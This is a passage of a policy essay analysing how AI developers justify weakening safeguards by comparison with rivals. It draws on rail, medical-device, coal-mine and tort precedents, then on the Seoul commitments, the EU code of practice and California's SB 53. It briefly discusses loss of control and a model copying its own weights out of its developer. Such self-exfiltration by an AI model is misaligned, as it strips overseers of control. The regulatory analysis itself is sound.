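Railways, medical device makers and coal companies also justify what they do by comparing it with what already exists, and regulators and courts have had decades to learn where such comparisons go wrong. Comparisons with competitors are rarer. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more people. They mention one partial precedent, in biosecurity research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

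### Railways and the proven system

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. A new signalling system could therefore be slightly worse at handling one hazard if it made up for this elsewhere.

EU rail safety rules include a similar comparison. A railway planning a significant change can show that a hazard is under control by following an established code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the frequency and severity of accidents directly. *Training in Budapest Technical University on CSM-RA* (Castellani, 2017) sets out these three options for the French railway company SNCF. An independent assessment body then checks the railway's work, under rules that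 the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) explains in its guidance.

Under the EU's Regulation 402/2013, a railway can compare a new system with an existing one only if the existing system has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and has similar functions and operating conditions. Suppose three existing systems cause 2, 3 and 9 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, and the regulator would no longer approve the third. A new system would then have to cause no more than 3, whereas a company that could measure itself against its least careful rival would only have to beat 9. The rail baseline also tends to improve, because a safer system becomes part of the state of the art that later ones have to match. When AI developers are measured against their competitors, a careless developer can lower the standard for everyone.

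AI regulators could borrow the idea that a product must be good enough to win approval before anyone can use it as a baseline, but they would have more trouble finding such a baseline. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) notes that serious accidents on European railways are very rare. Railways have long records to prove it. No frontier model has been in use long enough to show that it won't contribute to a catastrophe, and each new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, so the two may not be similar enough to compare. A railway without a suitable baseline could turn to a code of practice or estimate the risk directly. AI developers have few established codes, and they find it hardest to estimate catastrophic risk directly.

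### Medical devices and the chain of comparisons

Before 1976, most medical devices in the United States reached patients without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress then required evidence of safety and effectiveness for high-risk devices. For most moderate-risk devices that need a review, a company only has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions about safety.

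Since 1990, companies have been able to use a predicate that reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. These comparisons can form long chains, and the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that many of them start from devices nobody had tested. The FDA had sorted the devices on sale before 1976 into risk classes by type, without assessing whether individual products were safe. The institute concluded that the process couldn't become a test of safety as long as a company only had to match a previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the process.

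Small differences can also accumulate along a chain of comparisons, which researchers call predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traces the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, through a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories. Its ancestors included one device in the same category as operating tables and another in a category for surgical gauze. The paper also describes a metal hip implant, the ASR XL, that combined features of three earlier devices. Each of the three seemed safe, so the new implant went on sale without clinical testing of the combination. Its maker later had to recall it because it shed particles.

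The FDA seldom refuses to find a medical device substantially equivalent to an earlier one on the grounds that its technology is new. According to the Institute of Medicine, about 15% of the moderate- and high-risk submissions the agency decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 had new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of those substantially equivalent.

It is less clear how much harm this has done. The institute didn't believe there was a public health crisis, but it thought the available data were too poor to show whether the devices were safe. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Companies issued the most serious type of recall for 0.8% of the devices cleared by comparison and 5.2% of those with full approval. But devices that need full approval are riskier by definition,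 so this doesn't show that comparison is the better test.

The evidence on the choice of predicate is stronger. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious type of recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to face one themselves. Using such a predicate is usually legal, because the law rules out only devices that the FDA has itself removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. The FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) advised companies to avoid predicates with design-related recalls, but the advice wasn't binding, and the agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the guidance as "under construction".

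MedTech Dive reports on a second study, in which companies that cited older predicates were less likely to have to recall the new device, possibly because there had been more time for an older device's faults to appear. A developer that compares its model with one a rival released last month has no such record to rely on.

The main lesson for AI is that showing a product is as safe as an earlier one is reassuring only if somebody has checked the earlier one. If the first powerful models were released without good evidence that they were safe, later comparisons with them can't supply it, even if each one is accurate. The medical device system also has a way to correct itself that AI developers lack. Faulty implants injure patients a few at a time, so doctors can report the injuries, companies can recall the product and researchers can count the recalls, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen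 without any such warning.

### Coal mines and the supplier who would step in

Coal companies and the governments that license them have often argued that if a mine doesn't open, somebody else will supply the coal, so refusing permission won't reduce emissions. Lawyers call this the market substitution defence, and it is very close to the argument AI developers make.

The US Bureau of Land Management took into account what other mines would produce when considering four coal leases in Wyoming in 2010. The leases would extend the life of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 6% of American emissions in 2008. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to national emissions, because other mines would replace all of the coal.

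Two environmental groups challenged this, and the Tenth Circuit appeals court agreed with them in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The bureau had itself written that the replacement coal would probably cost more. Higher prices lead some power companies to use less coal, yet the bureau assumed that demand wouldn't change. The judges found that the bureau lacked the data to support its conclusion. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, they added that even with enough data they would have rejected the assumption of perfect substitution as "irrational", because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

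Even a small error in that assumption matters at this scale. If other mines had replaced 95% of the coal, and carbon-free power or lower consumption had made up the rest, refusing the leases would have prevented about 19 million tons of emissions a year.

WildEarth Guardians, one of the two groups, had given the bureau no factual support for its own view that replacing so much coal would be difficult. It still won, because the bureau was the one claiming that its decision made no difference. The court ordered a new analysis but did not cancel the leases, and mining had already begun under three of the four. The law requires agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions, but an agency that does so honestly can still approve a mine.

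The argument also failed in Australia, where Gloucester Resources wanted to dig the Rocky Hill coal mine in New South Wales. In the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019), the company's expert predicted that seaborne trade in coking coal, the steelmaking coal the mine would produce, would grow from 300 to 370 million tonnes a year by 2035. The opponents' expert replied that this forecast left out the policies needed to meet the world's climate targets, and cited a scenario in which global demand fell by 39% by 2040. Whether another mine would replace Rocky Hill's coal therefore depended partly on whether governments did what they had promised. The claim that others will build powerful AI anyway has the same weakness, because it also depends partly on what governments do.

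The judge refused the mine partly because of its effects on the landscape and the local community. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), his review of the expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the substitution defence. He also objected to its logic, reasoning that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might cause the same one. A similar argument supports setting a limit on an AI developer's risk that doesn't depend on its rivals.

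Other courts have given the defence weight. In *Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith* (2016), Queensland's Court of Appeal upheld a lower court's treatment of the proposed Alpha mine. The lower court had heard evidence and found that power stations would produce at least as much greenhouse gas without the mine as with it. A finding based on evidence about the market is much stronger than the Wyoming bureau's assumption.

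A developer that says a rival would replace its model should likewise have to show how much of the harm would still happen with the rival's model. But perfect substitution is more plausible for some AI models than for coal. Burning a tonne of coal leaves less for everyone else, so losing a mine raises the price, whereas any number of people can download the same open-weight model without using it up. However, economists can use years of sales data to estimate how coal buyers respond to prices, and nobody has comparable data on people who want to build biological weapons.

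### When each wrongdoer can point to another

Courts usually decide whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened without that person's conduct (the "but for" test). This test applies the marginal risk subtraction to past harm. If the harm would have happened anyway, the person is not considered its cause under the test.

The test fails when each of two wrongdoers would have caused the harm alone. Suppose two careless campers each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Each camper can truthfully say that the house would have burned without him, so under the test neither is liable. American courts have generally held both liable anyway.

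Williams and colleagues apply the same idea to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines. They suppose that exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions wouldn't have saved the worker, because the other four failed to take any. They note that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

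The best-known real asbestos case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), dealt with a different problem. Several employers had wrongfully exposed workers who later developed mesothelioma, and medical science couldn't establish whose asbestos had caused it. If two employers had exposed a man equally, he could show only a 50% chance that either had caused his illness, and English law normally requires more than 50%. He would have lost against both, even though one or both had certainly caused it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was enough to show that each employer had materially increased the risk.

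The judges meant this as a narrow exception. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma the same year, so a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible employers.

AI could produce both problems. If a hacker used three companies' models in an attack, nobody might be able to tell whose help was decisive, which resembles *Fairchild*. The campers' fires are closer to the earlier example of three developers who each add little risk because the others would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. The rule for the two fires would help against a developer whose marginal risk really was zero, but *Fairchild* alone wouldn't help much, since each employer in that case had increased the risk.

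A company that weakens a safeguard because of a competitor may be in a particularly poor position. Williams and colleagues point out that the company acknowledged the danger by installing the safeguard, so it would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

These rules decide who pays after an injury, but they can also affect whether one developer's withdrawal would prevent it. If each camper expects to pay for half of a £400,000 house, each has a £200,000 incentive to put out his fire, even if he thinks the other won't. Liability could give AI developers a similar incentive to keep a safeguard that a rival has dropped. That incentive is much weaker for the worst catastrophes, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns and few of the victims might be alive to sue.

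## What AI laws, codes and regulators accept as a baseline

Liability rules apply after somebody has been hurt. Governments have also tried to settle in advance how much risk an AI developer may create, through promises companies made at a summit in Seoul, a European law with a code on how to follow it, and a California statute. The questions for each are whether a developer judges its risk absolutely or by comparison, what it compares itself with, whether a rival's conduct can lower its duty, and who decides.

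None of the three gives developers general permission to weaken safeguards because a rival has. The European code comes closest, but only for protection against theft. But all three let companies choose their own limits, so a company can write a comparison with rivals into those limits.

### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments that sixteen companies had agreed to. The sixteen included all six companies that later adopted provisions about competitors, as well as xAI and Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to continue developing and deploying its models only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, as the UK government summarised it, a company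 would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

As written, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commit each company to an absolute limit on the risk from its own models. The full text has no exception for what competitors do.

A competitor clause can conflict with that limit. In the first section's worked example, dropping a biology filter raised a firm's own risk from 3 points to 5 but left total risk unchanged. If the firm had set its threshold at 4 points, dropping the filter would break the Seoul promise but still satisfy OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. If the threshold were 6 points, dropping it would break neither rule.

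OpenAI could reply that the safeguards it normally requires include a margin, so a somewhat weaker filter would still keep its model below the threshold. That may be true, but this argument is about OpenAI's own model and would be just as strong if the careless rival didn't exist.

Anthropic's 2024 clause is harder to reconcile with Seoul. It applied when a rival's weaker safeguards meant that the rival's actions "pose a serious risk for the world", as quoted by Williams and colleagues. If so, an equally capable Anthropic model with equally weak safeguards would also pose a serious risk. The clause let Anthropic create that risk on the grounds that a rival was already doing so.

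Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also makes an exception when the company judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The Seoul promise allows neither this exception nor the one for models much like public ones with weaker security. Under the promise, a company whose model is over the threshold has to stop, however useful the model would be. Google DeepMind also argues that its security recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field followed them. This could well be right, but how much good a safeguard does for society doesn't settle whether a model's remaining risk is tolerable, which is what the promise is about.

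Meta's approach fits the letter of the commitments better. Companies may define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or "other relevant risk factors". Because Meta's threshold includes a comparison with other models, the company can release a model as dangerous as any on the market without breaking its promise. But under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. It is doubtful that anyone could do this for Meta's threshold, because it depends on everything else an attacker might have used.

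All six companies adopted their broader provisions after making the promise. They may not have broken it, because the commitments themselves allow changes. Given "the evolving state of the science", the companies' approaches to everything in paragraphs I to VIII may change, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could arguably drop it, explain why, and still keep the commitments.

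Anthropic did roughly this in February 2026, when it gave up its unconditional promise about its own models. One of its reasons, that tests for biological risk were inconclusive, is about the state of the science, but its fear of what careless rivals would do is not. However, the text only requires a company to give its reasons, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether they qualify.

The companies also choose the thresholds. They should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing their models and frameworks. At the same summit, according to the UK government, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Meta added a comparison with its rivals to its own threshold, which a company couldn't do to a shared threshold written by governments.

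Rivals can also affect whether the commitments apply. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore fall outside them because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous than before. The EU's AI Act also defines the models it regulates most strictly partly by comparison with the most advanced ones. But it presumes a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computational operations, and that threshold doesn't change when a rival releases a better model.

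### What the EU counts as acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can demonstrate that it is doing so. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. The Act applies to companies that sell in the EU whether or not they sign.

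Under the code, a company has to:

1. identify the risks, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation;
2. estimate the probability and severity of each, in numbers or in words;
3. define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and justify how it uses them to decide what is acceptable;
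4. add a safety margin, in case its tests missed something, the model improves or someone gets round the safeguards;
5. go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable.

If a risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company has to fix this before proceeding. It may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

The code is much closer to a fixed limit than Anthropic's current policy, which allows the company to go ahead at a high level of risk if it explains itself. A company following the code can't go ahead at a level of risk it considers unacceptable, even if a careless rival is about to release the same thing. In the EU, the rival has the same legal duties, so the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, can act against it. That is better than letting everyone else match the rival, but it doesn't help if the rival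 stays out of the European market or the AI Office is slow to act.

The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each company chooses its own level and has to justify it to the AI Office, so two companies with very different tolerances could both follow the code. Each company also assesses only the risk from its own model, so the code doesn't limit their combined risk.

#### Whether a company may compare itself with rivals

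Williams and colleagues conclude that a company may use open models as a baseline for security against theft. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models as a baseline for safety. The code's wording offers some support for both answers.

A company that wanted to use the comparison could start with the code's definitions of risk. The definition of biological weapons risk, for example, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and the definition of cyber risk uses the same phrase. If a rival's model has already lowered those barriers, a second model may hardly lower them further. The code also suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market as one way to gather information about a risk.

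On the other side, the company has to show that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. In the worked example, that means the firm's own 3 points, not the change it makes to the total. The code's security commitment explicitly exempts models weaker than an open model, but its safety commitment does not, and a lawyer would probably infer that the drafters left the exemption out on purpose. The definitions also cover more than lowering barriers, so a model that helps with an attack can count as a risk even if it isn't the first to do so.

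The stricter reading seems better, especially since signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But even on the looser reading, a company could hardly use the comparison for loss of control. The code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and a rival's uncontrollable model doesn't make the company's own any easier to shut down.

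#### How a rival can raise the duty

Elsewhere in the code, comparison with rivals makes the rules stricter. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art". The code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. If one company develops a filter that stops 95 dangerous requests in 100, another whose filter stops 80 may no longer be doing enough. The main exception is a company that can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

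Anthropic's similar promise to match competitors' better safeguards depends on the cost of doing so. The code has no such condition, although it requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risk.

A rival's accident can also mean that a company has to do more. Each company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to think that explanation no longer holds. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model could be such a reason. So if a rival's model escaped its controls, a company with a comparable model might have to reconsider its assessment. Under a competitor clause, the same accident could let the company do less, because it would be evidence that the rival's safeguards were weaker.

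The Model Report must also cover how a model changes the risks that others have to manage, such as through a new design that needs far less computing power or a technique that makes it easier to spread training over many sites. This is relevant to the main difficulty with the broad argument, which is a careful developer's effect on everyone else. But the examples are all technical, and a company doesn't have to report that its release is likely to make its competitors hurry.

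### Matching a model already judged safe

The code does let a company rely on comparison to reduce some of its obligations. It can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model, for a particular risk. To do so, it has to meet three conditions:

- It doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date tests, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk.
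- It knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

If the model meets these conditions, the company no longer has to give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, for continued testing after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update to its report and doesn't have to publish a summary of the report.

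The comparison reduces the checking required, and some of the reductions make it harder for outsiders who might find a mistake to do so. But it doesn't lower the standard of safety. The company still has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, protect the model appropriately and report to the AI Office.

A careless rival's model would rarely qualify as the reference. A model released after the code's publication in July 2025 qualifies only if it has been through the full assessment, its risks were judged acceptable, and the AI Office has its report. The company making the comparison must also know enough about the model, which the code assumes if the company built it or has everything needed to assess it fully, including the weights. A company that knows a competitor's closed model only from its website and published test scores falls far short of this. If the company is uncertain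 about the reference model, it has to allow a wider safety margin.

This avoids much of the difficulty companies have in judging one another's safeguards, because it rules out most comparisons that would require guessing.

In other respects the rule resembles the American system for medical devices, including some of its weaknesses. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been through the code's assessment, much as devices sold before 1976 became the starting point for later approvals. Small differences could also add up. If a reference model scores 60 on a biology test, and each successor scores one point higher and becomes the next reference, the tenth successor will score 70, even though the company considered each one-point increase immaterial.

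The code protects against this better than the device rules do. A newer model can become a reference only after a full assessment finds its risks acceptable, so the company has to look at the model's own risk at every step, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. A model also can't be a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, whereas a recalled medical device can usually still be a predicate.

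### When a thief could download something better

The code makes its clearest allowance for what others have released in its security commitment. A company normally has to protect its models against theft and unauthorised access, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

The exemption is the most convincing version of the narrow argument for theft, since nobody needs to steal a model when they can download a better one for free. It applies only if the downloadable model is better, not just equally good. Unlike Google DeepMind's provision, it doesn't count a public chatbot whose weights are secret.

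One release is enough to exempt every weaker model, no matter who made the released model or how carefully. The code doesn't require that a regulator would still approve the better model, as European rail rules do for an existing system. For theft, it arguably doesn't need to, because once a model's weights are public, a thief can use them whether or not a regulator would have approved the release.

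If open models stay about four months behind in general ability, as Epoch AI estimates, the exemption might remove the required protection from a leading closed model released in January by around May or soon after. The timing depends on which capabilities the company compares, and the code doesn't specify them. Open models seem to lag further behind on cyberattacks, so a closed model could be weaker than them in general but still better at hacking. A company that compared only general ability could therefore stop protecting the model while a thief still had a good reason to steal it.

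The exemption's larger weakness is that it removes protection against a model copying its own weights out of the company. The code's definition of insider threats covers this kind of self-copying and other threats from AI models, as well as dishonest or disgruntled employees, but the exemption removes the whole security commitment. A criminal has no reason to steal a model when a better one is free, but that doesn't make it safe for the model to escape. The company would still have to keep the risk of losing control acceptable under the rest of the code, which might require many of the same precautions, but it would no longer have a specific duty to take them.

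### What changed between the drafts

The code went through three drafts before the final version. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) would have made it much harder for each company to set its own standard. For every risk, a company would have had to name a level that it considered unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, it would have had to express that level on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", following any guidance from the AI Office about which level to choose.

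The final version no longer included the common scale. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the final drafting round also removed a fixed security standard, RAND's SL3, which describes protection against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Lexis+ describes how the third draft treated acceptable risk.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final version, July 2025 |
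|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Company names an unacceptable level for each risk, on a common scale where possible | Company sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers | Company defines and justifies its own tiers or other criteria |
| Security | In line with SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | Company's own goal, with some minimum threats; none if a better open model exists |
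| Public summary of the Model Report | Expected, with redactions | Expected for every model, with redactions | Not needed for "similarly safe or safer" models |

The loss of the common scale matters most for comparing companies. A common scale would have let the AI Office compare every company's limit directly and see which was the most permissive. Now it has to compare tiers that each company has defined in its own terms, which is harder and more open to dispute.

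The change to security was limited. A company sets its own goal, but the goal has to cover insiders and an outside group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and good existing tools, but no initial access to the company. A company can't use its rivals' weaker security as a reason to lower that minimum. It can stop applying the minimum to a model only if an open model has surpassed that model.

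The final text is stricter in at least two respects. The second draft encouraged companies to consider the benefits of a release when justifying it, and the benefits they would lose by adding safeguards. The final rules on justifying a release mention only risks. A company like Anthropic, which believes it does good by being at the frontier, therefore can't offset an unacceptable risk with its safety research or its influence on policy.

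The test for relying on a similar model also became more precise. In the second draft, two models were similar if they were close enough that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risks, and a company in doubt could ask the AI Office. The final version replaced researchers' expected opinion with test scores and a requirement that the company know the reference model well, both of which the company and a regulator can check.

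### California's baseline

California's SB 53 starts its definition of catastrophic risk with an absolute amount of harm. It then excludes the risk from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model).

When measuring its model's risk, a developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook or on a public website, but not information available only from rival chatbots. If ten chatbots explain how to make a toxin and no book or website does, the eleventh developer can't exclude that explanation from its catastrophic risk because the other ten already give it. This baseline is close to the pre-AI type, but it changes as books and websites do, and some of their content may have come from AI. If somebody posts a chatbot's instructions on a public website, a developer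 could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model. One model's output could then indirectly lower the measured risk of all the others.

The exclusion also applies only to information. It does not cover a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself or escapes its developer's control, regardless of what people can read elsewhere.

But this baseline only determines which risks the law covers, not how much of a covered risk a developer may create. Large developers have to follow their published frameworks, but they set the thresholds and choose the safeguards themselves. If a developer's framework included a competitor clause like OpenAI's, the developer could weaken a filter because of a rival and still be following its framework, as the law requires, provided it met the clause's conditions. Without the clause, it would have to revise its framework first or risk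 a penalty for breaking it.
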